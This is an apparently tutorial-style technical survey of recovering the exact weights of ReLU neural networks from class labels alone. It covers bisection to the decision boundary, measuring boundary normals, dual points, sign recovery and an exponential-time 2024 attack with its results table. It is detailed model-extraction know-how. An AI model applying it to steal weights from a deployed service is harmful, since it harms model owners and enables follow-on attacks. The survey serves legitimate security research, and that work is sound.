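# Recovering the exact weights of ReLU networks from class labels alone

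## ReLU networks, label-only access and the meaning of exact recovery

Model extraction means reconstructing a machine-learning model using only the answers it gives to chosen inputs. It is hardest when the model is a neural network that returns only a class label, such as "dog" or "car", without a score. Since 2024, cryptographers have published attacks that use such labels to recover the network's weights, which are the numbers produced by training. The goal is to recover the actual values rather than build a similar network that gets most answers right.

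*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes two motives for extracting a model, theft and reconnaissance. Theft spares the attacker the cost of training, which can be high. In reconnaissance, the attacker uses the weights to prepare other attacks in private, such as searching for inputs that fool the model or testing whether a particular record was in its training data.

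Cryptographers took up the problem because neural networks resemble block ciphers, which also alternate secret linear steps with public nonlinear ones. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) argued in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that finding the weights by queries amounts to a chosen-plaintext attack in which the weights are the key. Unlike ciphers, neural networks are not designed to resist such attacks. The label-only version of the problem dates back at least to 1991, when Baum showed how to learn networks of up to four neurons approximately from labels in polynomial time, according to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues. That 2024 paper, published in 2025, was the first to claim polynomial-time extraction of deep networks from labels.

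### The network and its cells

A fully connected ReLU network with r hidden layers turns an input vector x into an output f(x) as follows:

h₀ = x

hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, r

f(x) = Wᵣ₊₁hᵣ + bᵣ₊₁

Each Wₖ is a matrix of weights and each bₖ is a vector of biases. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, sets every negative entry to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). One row of Wₖ, together with its entry in bₖ, makes one neuron. The entries of f(x) are the logits, one per class, and the label is the class with the largest logit. A two-class network can use a single logit, whose sign determines the label. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues trained their main test network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. The network has 3,072 inputs, hidden layers of 256, 256, 256 and 64 neurons, and ten logits, which makes 832 hidden neurons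 and 935,370 parameters.

A neuron is on, or active, when the number going into its ReLU is positive, and off otherwise. Suppose we know which neurons are on at x. Then each ReLU does nothing more than multiply by a diagonal matrix Dₖ, with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off, and the whole network collapses into one affine formula:

f(y) = Wᵣ₊₁DᵣWᵣ ⋯ D₁W₁y + β

Here β collects the bias terms. The formula holds for every input y with the same on/off pattern as x, and the set of those inputs is called a cell. The matrix product through layer k, Γₖ = DₖWₖ ⋯ D₁W₁, is the local linear map to that layer. It maps a small change in the input to the resulting change in hₖ.

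Cells meet where a neuron switches on or off. A neuron's activation boundary is the set of inputs at which its ReLU receives exactly zero, and any input on it is a critical point. For a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b, the boundary is the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. For a neuron in layer k, it is the set where w·hₖ₋₁(x) + b = 0, which is flat inside each cell but typically bends where it crosses the activation boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer.

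A toy case makes this concrete. Take two inputs, two hidden neurons and one logit:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1

with the label "yes" when f is positive and "no" otherwise. The activation boundaries are the two axes, and the cells are the four quadrants. In the upper right quadrant both neurons are on, f equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the label changes along the slanting line x₁ + x₂ = 1. In the lower right quadrant the second neuron is off, f equals x₁ − 1, and the label changes along the vertical line x₁ = 1. These two pieces meet at the point (1, 0), which lies on the axis where the second neuron switches.

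The same holds in any number of dimensions. Inside a cell, the border between two classes is the set where two affine functions are equal, so it is flat. Each flat piece is a facet of the decision boundary, and the boundary can bend only where some neuron switches.

### What one answer can reveal

Jagielski and colleagues sorted query access into five levels, which later papers number S1 to S5.

| Level | Answer to one query |
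|---|---|
| S1 | The label of the most likely class |
| S2 | That label and its probability score |
| S3 | Labels and scores of the k most likely classes |
| S4 | Scores of all classes |
| S5 | All the logits |

Hard-label access is S1, and S2 and above are score access. Most of the older attacks assume S5. Moving from S5 to S4 makes the attack only a little harder because, as Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) point out in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, the usual conversion of logits into probabilities is smooth, so the sudden changes caused by a switching neuron are still visible in the probabilities.

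The drop to S1 is much steeper. Ten logits in 64-bit arithmetic fill 640 bits, while a label from C classes carries at most log₂(C) bits, which is 1 for two classes, about 3.3 for ten and just under 10 for a thousand. The label carries less whenever the attacker could have guessed it.

This sets a minimum number of queries. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) count 64 × (m − n) secret bits in a network with m parameters and n neurons. They subtract n because the scale of each neuron is arbitrary. For the CIFAR-10 network above, that comes to about 60 million bits. If none of them were predictable, an attacker would need at least 18 million labels to recover them all, whatever the method, or at least 5 million to recover 18 bits per weight.

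Scarcity of bits is not the main obstacle, though. Attacks on logits find critical points by a change of slope, and labels have no slope. The basic measurement of Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov is a second difference: query three points in a row along some direction Δ and compute

[f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε

Inside a cell, f is affine and the measurement is zero. At a critical point x of one neuron in layer k, one of the two small steps raises the neuron's input by some amount t and the other lowers it by t. ReLU passes only the increase. Since ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) = |t|, the measurement is g·|w·Γₖ₋₁Δ|, where w holds the neuron's weights and g is the factor that the later layers apply. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in the same form. The attacker repeats the measurement for many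 directions Δ to get a system of equations for w.

Along the line x₂ = ½ in the toy network, the logit stays at −½ until x₁ = 0 and then rises with slope 1 as x₁ increases. An attacker who sees the logit can detect the kink at x₁ = 0 and so find a point on the first neuron's activation boundary. An attacker who sees only labels gets "no" on both sides of the kink. The label changes later, at x₁ = ½, where neither neuron switches on or off. This change shows only that the logit has passed zero (or, with many classes, that the top two logits have tied).

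So when the three-point test is run on labels, it gives zero at almost every critical point and a nonzero result only where that result is of no use. Chen and colleagues report that researchers who had built score-based attacks all regarded label-only answers as a defence. An attacker can get around this defence by looking for the rare inputs that lie on both the decision boundary and an activation boundary, like (1, 0) in the toy case.

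### What counts as exact recovery

Nobody can recover a network's exact weights from queries, even with all the logits, because many different choices of weights define the same function. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes no output if the columns of the next weight matrix are reordered to match. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any c > 0, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c also changes no output. Canales-Martínez and colleagues add that one can merge two identical neurons, or delete a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. To fix the scale, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, give every hidden neuron a weight vector of length one and leave only the output layer unnormalised.

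Labels give somewhat less information about the weights than logits do. The largest logit stays the largest if we multiply all the logits by the same positive number or add the same function of the input to each. We can therefore add the same row vector to every row of the last layer's weight matrix Wᵣ₊₁, and the same constant to every entry of its bias bᵣ₊₁, without changing any label. Only the differences between rows affect the labels, and only up to a common scale. With 64 neurons in the last hidden layer, 66 numbers (64 weights, a bias and a scale) cannot be recovered with any number of queries.

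Multiplying all logits by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each doesn't change the labels, so an attacker can copy the classifier without knowing the scale or the shift. The shift doesn't affect probability scores either, but the scale does. Even a perfect label-only attack therefore leaves unknown one number that the attacker needs to reproduce the victim's scores.

Exact recovery means finding parameters that equal the victim network's up to these symmetries and rounding. Papers use several easily confused measures of how close a recovery is to exact.

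The strictest measure of recovery compares parameters. After the order and scale of the neurons are aligned, it is the largest difference between a true weight and its estimate. Functional equivalence compares outputs. In the working definition of Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ for x drawn from S. Chen and colleagues adapted this to labels by comparing the copy with c·f, for some fixed c > 0. Label agreement is a weaker measure. It is the share of inputs, drawn from a distribution that the experimenter chooses, on which victim and copy return the same class. Ito and colleagues use it to evaluate their 2026 attack and report over 98% agreement on 100,000 inputs from a standard Gaussian.

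Networks with the same parameters compute the same function, and networks that compute the same function assign the same labels, but neither converse always holds. A copy can agree on every sampled input and still be wrong in cells that contain no samples. It can also be right on the sampled inputs with the wrong weights. If a neuron is active on every input the attacker tries, its effect on those inputs is purely linear, and other weights can absorb it. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) deliberately use this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*.

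Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, even given both sets of weights. They also constructed networks of depth 2 and width 3k that take on the order of pᵏ queries to extract, even with full access to the logits, where p is the number of values an input coordinate can take. The output of these networks is nonzero on only a tiny fraction of the input space, which the attacker has to find by chance. Any claim of efficient extraction therefore assumes that the target network is not of this kind.

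Exact recovery differs from the more familiar way to copy a model, in which the attacker collects the victim's answers on many inputs and trains a new network on them. Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely such an imitation can match the victim on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They gave the imitator the victim's own starting weights and the same order of training examples. The copies still matched the victim on only 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of uniformly random inputs, because tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic were enough to make training produce a different function. Agreement also varied widely with the inputs tested, which is a good reason to distrust any agreement figure reported without its input distribution.

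### The standard assumptions

Nearly all of this work makes the same four assumptions, and none of them is innocent.

The attacker is assumed to know the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. Recent work is starting to relax this assumption. Shen and colleagues recovered depth and widths along with the weights in practice, though with score access. For label-only access, there is so far an argument but no experiment. Shen and colleagues report that an extended version of the paper by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues proposes finding a layer's width by counting the distinct neurons that show up in the bends of the decision boundary.

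The attacker may submit any vector of real numbers. This assumption is probably the hardest to meet in a deployed service. An interface that takes images with 8-bit pixels allows only 256 values per coordinate, and the attacks need steps far smaller than the gap between adjacent values.

The victim and the attacker both compute with high precision, usually 64-bit floating point. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues argue that more precision takes little extra computing time for the accuracy it adds, because with k times as many bits, rounding errors shrink exponentially while the arithmetic takes about k² times as long.

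Finally, the network consists of fully connected layers with ReLU. This form also covers convolutions, the usual building block of image networks, because a convolution is multiplication by a matrix with many repeated and zero entries. *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks...* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies that case with labels alone. Label-only attacks exist for convolutional networks with average pooling, but *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch, as an open problem. The method needs an activation function with a sharp corner, because a smooth function such as the sigmoid has no critical points to find.

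### One layer at a time, signature before sign

The attacks recover the first hidden layer, use it to compute h₁ for any input, and then treat the rest as a network with one layer fewer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues describe this as peeling off the layer. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes the same order for attacks that use raw outputs and those that use labels. The first-layer method can be reused because the activation boundary of a second-layer neuron, which is bent in input space, is a flat hyperplane in the coordinates of h₁.

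It applies, but the attacker can freely choose only x, not h₁, whose entries are never negative and typically about half zero. A neuron's weights on the zero coordinates have no effect at that input, so a single observation reveals only part of the weight vector, and the attacker has to combine several observations from different cells.

Recovering each neuron in a layer takes two steps. The attacker first locates the neuron's activation boundary, the solutions of w·h + b = 0. Multiplying w and b by any nonzero number α leaves this boundary unchanged, so the attacker learns only αw and αb with α unknown, which is called the neuron's signature. The magnitude of α does not matter, because positive rescaling is a symmetry of the network. The second step is to find the sign of α, which determines the side of the boundary on which the neuron is active.

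Replacing ReLU(x₁) with ReLU(−x₁) in the toy network leaves the activation boundary on the vertical axis but changes the label at (2, 0) from "yes" to "no". In general, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so a sign error changes a neuron's output by its entire input z, which is zero only on the boundary. The attacker would then compute the wrong h for that layer and search for the next layer's neurons in the wrong coordinates. Each sign is one bit, but an attacker who can't test neurons separately has to guess the signs for a whole layer at once, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

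## Finding the decision boundary and the points where it bends

To find the points where the decision boundary bends, Carlini and colleagues look for a change of class, follow the boundary from there until it turns, and measure its tilt on both sides of the bend. All three steps rely on bisection, and the toy network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 is small enough to work through them by hand.

### From two labels to a bend

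The attacker draws random inputs until two of them, a and b, have different labels. The label must change somewhere on the line between them. To find where, the attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Each query halves the interval, so shrinking an interval of length 1 to length ε takes about log₂(1/ε) queries. In 64-bit arithmetic, with inputs of size about 1, the search must stop after about 52 queries because no floating-point numbers remain between the two ends.

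In the toy network, take a = (0, 0), which gets "no", and b = (1, 1), which gets "yes". Bisection leads to the boundary point p = (½, ½). Chen and colleagues use a variant that starts at a random input and moves forwards or backwards along a random direction until the label changes. They return the end of the final interval that still has the starting label, so their p is always very slightly to one side of the boundary. Any method based on labels leaves a small offset, which causes problems later.

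Next, the attacker takes a step from p in a random direction to a new input q, and bisects between q and whichever of a and b has the other label. If q = (0.75, 0.5), which gets "yes", the attacker bisects between q and a and finds a second boundary point at (0.6, 0.4). If the step was short enough, both boundary points are on the same facet, and the line through them runs along it. If the boundary bends between them, the line leaves the boundary immediately, and the attacker has to try again with a shorter step.

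The attacker follows that line, which in the toy network consists of the points (½ + t, ½ − t). Two queries are enough to check a position, one slightly to each side of the line. If they return different labels, the boundary still passes between them. The labels differ until t = ½. At (1.1, −0.1), both queries return "yes" because the boundary has turned away from the line. The attacker then bisects over t to narrow down the location of the bend, s = (1, 0).

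Finally, the attacker bisects along the first coordinate from (1.1, −0.1) to get back to the boundary on the far side, at r = (1, −0.1). The attacker now has p and r, which lie on neighbouring facets, and the point s where those facets meet.

For each position t on the line, let β(t) be the signed distance the attacker has to move along the first coordinate to reach the boundary. In the toy network, β(t) is 0 up to t = ½ and ½ − t after that, so β has a kink exactly where the boundary bends. The attack is possible because the three-point test, which gives nothing on raw labels, works on β. Each value of β requires a whole bisection.

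### Measuring a boundary normal

Knowing where the boundary bends is not enough. The attacker also needs its orientation on each side, meaning the boundary normal m at p and at r. On a facet, a small displacement stays on the boundary exactly when it is perpendicular to m. The attacker picks a reference coordinate, moves from the boundary point by a small α along another coordinate i, and then bisects along the reference coordinate for the displacement β that leads back to the boundary. The total displacement is perpendicular to m, so

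mᵢα + m_ref β = 0, and therefore mᵢ/m_ref = −β/α.

At (½, ½) in the toy network, a step of α = 0.01 along x₂ takes the attacker into "yes", and a step of β = −0.01 along x₁ leads back to the boundary. The ratio is 1 and the normal points along (1, 1). Repeating this for every coordinate except the reference gives all the ratios, and so the whole normal up to length. (Carlini and colleagues print the ratio without its minus sign. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* has it, and an implementation that leaves it out gets a normal pointing in the wrong direction.)

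In the published descriptions, the attacker makes the two moves in the opposite order, first taking a fixed step along the reference coordinate and then searching along coordinate i. The algebra is the same, but the search can be much longer. If mᵢ is tiny, the attacker has to move a long way along coordinate i to make up for the step, and if mᵢ is zero, no movement along i leads back to the boundary. This happens at (1, −0.1) in the toy network, where the boundary is vertical, so moving up or down after a step to the right never reaches it. Chen and colleagues handle this by setting mᵢ to zero when the label does not change in either direction. Stepping along i and returning along the reference avoids the problem, provided the reference has a large component, because β is then never much longer than α.

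The cost follows directly. With d₀ input coordinates, one normal takes d₀ − 1 bisections of at most about log₂(1/ε) queries each, and a dual point needs two normals:

queries per normal ≈ (d₀ − 1) · log₂(1/ε)

queries per dual point ≈ 2(d₀ − 1) · log₂(1/ε)

Neither formula depends on the number of layers or neurons. For an image with 3,072 inputs and 50 queries per bisection, one normal takes about 154,000 queries and one dual point about 307,000. Finding the bend takes far fewer, at least when the attacker doubles the step until the line leaves the boundary and then bisects. Carlini and colleagues avoided the queries for the normals in their CIFAR-10 experiment by computing the normals from the known weights. Ito and colleagues measured the normals with queries and used about 266,000 per dual point on networks with 784 inputs. The formula gives about 78,000, but it leaves out the walk and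 any repeated measurements.

Greater precision takes few extra queries, because the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. When Chen and colleagues reduced ε from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁴ on a network with 2,048 inputs and four hidden neurons, the number of queries rose by 14%, close to the 17% that the formula predicts, while the largest error in any recovered parameter fell about 160-fold.

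Searches for adversarial examples, inputs altered just enough to change the label, use the same bisection when only labels are available. They bisect between a given picture and some input of another class, then move along the boundary to get as close to the picture as possible. This requires only a rough estimate of the normal, and there is no need to locate the bends.

### Why a bend gives away a neuron

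With two classes, the decision boundary bends only where some neuron switches on or off. Every bend is therefore a dual point, which lies on both the decision boundary and an activation boundary. The attacker can see only the decision boundary.

How much does a dual point reveal? Take a neuron in layer k with weight vector w, and let m_off and m_on be the true normals on the sides where it is off and on. When the neuron switches on, it adds its own contribution to the logit and nothing else changes, so

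m_on = m_off + g · wΓₖ₋₁.

As in the three-point test, Γₖ₋₁ is the local linear map to the previous layer (the identity for the first layer) and g is the factor from the later layers. The vector wΓₖ₋₁ is perpendicular to the activation boundary in input space.

Labels reveal the directions of the two normals but not their lengths. If the attacker knew the lengths, subtracting one normal from the other would be enough to recover the neuron's weights. In the toy network, (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), which is exactly the weight vector of the second neuron. An attacker who had scaled the first normal to (2, 2) would instead get (2, 2) − (1, 0) = (1, 2) and have no way of noticing the mistake.

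The attacker can still find the dual space without knowing the lengths of the normals. A small displacement δ that stays on both facets satisfies m_off·δ = 0 and m_on·δ = 0. Subtracting these equations gives g(wΓₖ₋₁)·δ = 0, and since g is not zero at a bend, δ also stays on the activation boundary. The attacker can therefore find a piece of the invisible activation boundary by intersecting two visible facets. The two equations are independent because the normals point in different directions, so each removes one dimension and the dual space has dimension d₀ − 2.

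The activation boundary itself has dimension d₀ − 1, so only one dimension is missing. For the CIFAR-10 network, a single dual point yields 3,070 of the boundary's 3,071 dimensions. If the toy network had a third input that neither neuron used, the facets would be the planes x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 1, which meet in a line. The second neuron's activation boundary, the plane x₂ = 0, contains that line, but so does every plane produced by rotating it about the line. A second dual space from the same neuron, at a different location, would determine which plane is the boundary. The attack recovers the weights by combining dual spaces in this way.

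Ito and colleagues store only the point s and the two normals rather than the full dual space, and compute a set of d₀ − 2 perpendicular directions when they need one. With 3,072 inputs, that means keeping about 9,200 numbers instead of 9.4 million. They also point out that the space is only locally meaningful. Although it extends forever, the real boundaries may bend away from it as soon as another neuron switches.

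The attacker cannot choose which neuron causes the bend, because the starting points and the direction of the walk are random. The attacker also cannot tell from a dual point alone which neuron, or even which layer, it belongs to.

### More than two classes

With ten classes there are 45 pairs of classes, and each pair can have its own stretch of boundary. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Normal Alignment*, define the boundary between classes a and b as the set of inputs where those two logits are equal and larger than all the others. The same reasoning then applies to the difference between the two logits. If u_a and u_b are the corresponding rows of the last weight matrix and r is the number of hidden layers, the normal is

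m = (u_a − u_b)Γᵣ.

The bisection hardly changes. The attacker treats every label as either "same as the starting point" or "different", so the search always ends at a change of class. The labels at the two ends of the final interval identify the pair of classes. If the sidestep leads to the boundary between a different pair, the attacker discards it and tries again.

With more than two classes, the decision boundary also has corners that no neuron causes. Where the logits for classes a, b and c tie for the largest value, the boundary between a and b splits into a boundary between a and c and one between b and c. An attacker who followed the boundary between a and c and mistook the corner for a dual point would compute a dual space that belongs to no neuron. Carlini and colleagues set these ties aside as rare, and they do make up a tiny share of the boundary. But a three-way tie imposes two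 equations, so ties fill spaces of dimension d₀ − 2, just as dual points do, and a long walk along the boundary can run into either. Ties are easy to recognise because the pair of labels on either side of the boundary changes at the corner, whereas it stays the same at a dual point.

More classes can also help. The factor g depends on u_a − u_b, so a neuron that has no effect on the boundary between cats and frogs may still bend the one between cats and airplanes.

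### Where the search goes wrong

A neuron that never bends the decision boundary has no dual points, and Carlini and colleagues accept that their attack can't find its weights. Sometimes this does no harm. For example, a third neuron in the toy network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 10) with an outgoing weight of 1, would switch on deep inside the "yes" region and push the logit further up. It would never change a label, so a copy of the classifier would give the same labels without it.

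With an outgoing weight of −2, though, the same neuron pulls the logit back down and creates a second boundary, beyond which the label is "no" again. In the upper right quadrant, this boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 19. The neuron is inactive everywhere on the old boundary and active everywhere on the new one, so it never switches at a point where the attacker could notice, even though it determines the labels of an infinite region.

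Carlini and colleagues think that normally trained networks are unlikely to contain neurons that don't affect the boundary's shape. That seems reasonable for a neuron that is on for about half of all inputs, since there are many places along the boundary where it could switch on or off. It is less convincing for a neuron that is almost always on or almost always off.

Steps that are too long also cause errors. If the attacker jumps over two bends before getting back to the boundary, the normals on the two sides differ by the contributions of two neurons, and the resulting dual space is in neither activation boundary. Ito and colleagues note that large steps miss bends, while small steps require far more queries. It helps to bisect back to the point where the line first left the boundary and to measure the second normal soon after that point. The attacker can also check for missed bends without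 making any queries. The facet through r, extended as a flat hyperplane, must cross the attacker's line exactly at s. If it crosses somewhere else, there was probably more than one bend.

This assumes that each bend is sharp enough to detect. If the boundary turns by an angle φ and the attacker's test can only detect gaps larger than τ, the line travels about τ/sin φ past the bend before the gap is large enough. Ito and colleagues estimate that when n neurons in a layer are active, each typically accounts for about 1/n of the squared length of the boundary's normal vector, assuming that neurons contribute about equally and independently. For n = 128, that means a bend of about 5 degrees and an overshoot of about 11τ, which is harmless. The bends the test misses come from neurons with an unusually weak effect on the logits.

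The attacker can also make the opposite mistake and detect a bend where there is none. No measured normal is exact, so the attacker's line always drifts away from the boundary, even where the boundary is straight. With an error of 10⁻⁸ in the direction and a tolerance of τ = 10⁻¹⁰, the test reports a bend after a distance of only 0.01. Ito and colleagues see this as one of the main obstacles to walking along the boundary with labels alone.

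An attacker can use the function β to distinguish a single bend from an error in the direction. The error gives β a constant slope, whereas at a real bend the slope changes. Three bisections at equally spaced positions are enough to tell the two apart, far fewer than measuring a new normal takes. Direction errors are a more serious obstacle when the attacker has to cross many facets in a row, as in the 2024 sign test, because each crossing requires a new normal with its own error.

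The hardest limit is the size of the facets. The formula for the normal holds only if every step of the measurement stays within the same two cells' worth of flat boundary, or more precisely, if no neuron switches between the boundary point and the point where the bisection ends. Making α smaller helps with this, but the error in each ratio is about ε/α, so α can't be too small either. Ito and colleagues add that a point just past a bend is still very close to the old facet, so that measuring there calls for extra care. The distances have to be well separated:

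ε ≪ α ≪ distance from the bend < size of the facet.

With ε = 10⁻¹⁴ and α = 10⁻⁶, the ratios are accurate to about eight digits, but the attacker needs facets much larger than 10⁻⁶ in every coordinate direction. The attacker can't measure smaller facets unless the victim computes with more precision, and if a facet is narrow in even one direction, a component of the normal will be wrong.

Chen and colleagues note that each component of a normal comes from its own bisection, so one wrong value leaves the others intact. When two of their measured normals agree in all but a few components, they treat both as measurements of the same facet and keep the version that occurs much more often. This works for them because they collect a great many boundary points on very small networks. In a large network, an attacker may see a given facet only once and have nothing to compare it with. It is then safer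 to repeat the measurement with a different α and drop the dual point if the answers disagree.

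## The 2024 attack that needed exponential time

A two-class network without hidden layers is a linear classifier. It outputs "yes" when w·x + b is positive and "no" otherwise, so its decision boundary is a hyperplane. The attacker needs only one boundary point p and the boundary normal at p. The normal gives the direction of w up to sign, and one query off the boundary determines the sign. The bias follows from w·p + b = 0. Only the common scale of w and b remains unknown.

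Lowd and Meek published an attack of this kind in 2005. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) reports tests of it on two-class logistic regression models, which are linear classifiers that can also return a confidence score. The attack took about 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times as many as are needed to solve for the weights from the scores.

### Baum's threshold networks

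The first results for hidden neurons were for threshold units, an older kind that outputs 1 when w·x + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Baum (1990), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm That Learns Two Hidden Unit Nets*, used chosen queries to learn networks with two such neurons, both with hyperplanes through the origin. *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991) extended the proof to four hidden neurons. Both methods are guaranteed to produce a copy that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability it gets most inputs right.

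Threshold networks are easier to recover than ReLU networks because their output is constant inside each cell, so the label can change only where a hidden neuron switches. Baum and Lang use this in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. The learner bisects between an input labelled "yes" and one labelled "no" to find a point on some neuron's hyperplane, then finds enough other points on the same hyperplane to solve for the weights. On random networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, the method recovered at least 197 of the hyperplanes in each of five trials.

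This guarantee does not extend beyond four neurons, because several hyperplanes can separate the same two inputs. The search may then keep finding the same few neurons and miss the others. ReLUs pose a more basic problem, because bisection usually ends at a point where no neuron switches.

### Facets where one neuron acts alone

Chen and colleagues reuse the method for linear classifiers. A ReLU network is affine inside each cell, so near a boundary point the logit is f(x) = m·x + β, and the attacker can measure m and β up to a positive factor. They call the set of pairs (m, β) for all possible on/off patterns the "model signature". It describes the whole network, unlike the signature of a single neuron. The attacker normalises each pair by dividing it by the absolute value of one component of m.

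On most facets, several neurons contribute to m at once. The attack relies on the facets where a neuron is the only active one in its layer. The toy network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 has two of these, and together with a third facet they give away everything:

- At (1, −0.1), only the first neuron is on. The normal is (1, 0), which is that neuron's weight vector.
- At (−0.1, 1), only the second neuron is on, and the normal (0, 1) is its weight vector.
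- At (½, ½), both are on. The normal (1, 1) must equal a₁(1, 0) + a₂(0, 1), so the outgoing weights are a₁ = a₂ = 1.

That leaves the two hidden biases b₁ and b₂ and the output bias c. The logit is zero at all three points, which gives three equations:

1 + b₁ + c = 0

1 + b₂ + c = 0

1 + b₁ + b₂ + c = 0

The only solution is b₁ = b₂ = 0 and c = −1, and the attacker has the whole network.

The same approach works for deeper networks, one layer at a time. To recover a neuron in layer i, the attacker uses a boundary point where that neuron is the only active one in its layer and every neuron in the other layers is on. (Chen and colleagues note that the layer just before it is the only other one that really has to be fully on.) If this neuron switched off too, the logit would be constant, so m_off in the formula m_on = m_off + g·wΓᵢ₋₁ is zero. What remains is

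m = g·wΓᵢ₋₁.

The attacker already knows Γᵢ₋₁ from the earlier layers, so each input coordinate gives one linear equation with the weights in w as the unknowns. The unknown size of g does not matter because the neuron's scale is arbitrary. A network with n hidden neurons requires n + 1 such boundary points, one for each hidden neuron and one for the output layer. The same points also give n + 1 equations for the n + 1 biases.

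The sign of g does matter, because a negative g reverses w. Chen and colleagues found a way to avoid guessing it separately for every neuron. Let z be the input to the one active neuron, which is positive, and let β′ be the logit that would result if the whole layer were off. At the boundary point,

g·z + β′ = 0,

so g has the opposite sign to β′. Since β′ is the same for every neuron in the layer, all their g's have the same sign. One guess per hidden layer is enough, and k hidden layers have only 2ᵏ combinations.

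This shortcut also shows that the attack works only on a restricted class of networks. In the network ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1, the logit is −x₂ − 1 where only the second neuron is on. That is always negative there, so the facet the attack needs doesn't exist. With one hidden layer, every outgoing weight must have the opposite sign to the output bias. If the signs were independent coin flips, one in 16 networks with four hidden neurons would meet this condition, and one in 2²⁵⁶ with 256. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the required pattern may not occur for some neurons and leave that case to future work.

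### Where the exponential cost comes from

Even when the right facets exist, the attacker can't recognise them, because a measured normal doesn't show which neurons were on. In the toy network, the attacker can't tell from the normals (1, 0) and (1, 1) that one comes from a single neuron and the other from a sum of two.

Chen and colleagues therefore use a brute-force search. They start from 8 × 2ⁿ random pairs of a starting point and a direction, hoping to hit every pattern they need, then measure the normals and remove duplicates. From the remaining facets, they choose n + 1, assign each one a role, guess the k signs and compute a network. They repeat this for every possible choice of facets, roles and signs.

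With four neurons in one hidden layer this is manageable. At most 15 patterns have at least one neuron on. There are 1,365 ways to choose four of them for the hidden neurons and 11 ways to choose a fifth for the output, which with two sign guesses makes 30,030 candidate networks. For larger n, there can be nearly 2ⁿ facets to choose from and n + 1 choices to make, which gives about (2ⁿ)ⁿ⁺¹ selections. Each candidate also requires solving about n systems of equations. The total is roughly

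n × 2^(n² + n + k).

For one layer of 256 neurons, that is about 2^65,801.

Carlini and colleagues instead describe the bottleneck as an exhaustive search over the signs of all the neurons in a layer. Each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations, so four neurons have 16 and 256 neurons have 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. At a billion combinations per second, the search for 256 neurons would take more than 10⁶⁰ years. Chen and colleagues avoid this search by guessing one sign per layer, but their method requires far more work to find the right facets.

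Nearly all the candidates are wrong, so the attack uses two filters. The first computes the candidate's affine maps for every possible on/off pattern and checks that the measured ones are among them, within some error tolerance. The second checks that the signs of g in the finished candidate match the guesses. This check also catches many candidates built from the wrong facets. Suppose the attacker takes (1, 1) and (0, 1) for the two neurons of the toy network and (1, 0) for the sum. The outgoing weights then come out as 1 and −1, but the method requires them to have the same sign.

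A wrong sign guess can get past both filters. In the toy network, it produces

−ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1,

which has exactly the same set of affine maps as the original and matches the guess that g is negative. But this network answers "no" everywhere. The last filter would reject it, because it compares the labels of the surviving candidates with the victim's on random inputs and keeps the candidate that agrees most often.

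### What the attack recovered

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on networks with random weights and on small trained classifiers. To train the classifiers, they split the ten classes of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into five pairs and trained a separate network on each pair. They did the same with CIFAR-10. The table gives their results at the finest precision they used for each network. A name such as 2048-4-1 means 2,048 inputs, four hidden neurons and one logit.

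| Network | Weights | Parameters | Queries | Largest parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512-2-1 | Random | 1,029 | 0.8 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2048-4-1 | Random | 8,201 | 12 million | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 25120-4-1 | Random | 100,489 | 107 million | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50240-2-1 | Random | 100,485 | 83 million | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 32-2-2-1 | Random | 75 | 0.2 million | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 512-2-2-1 | Random | 1,035 | 3.2 million | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
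| 1024-2-2-1 | Random | 2,059 | 5.9 million | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
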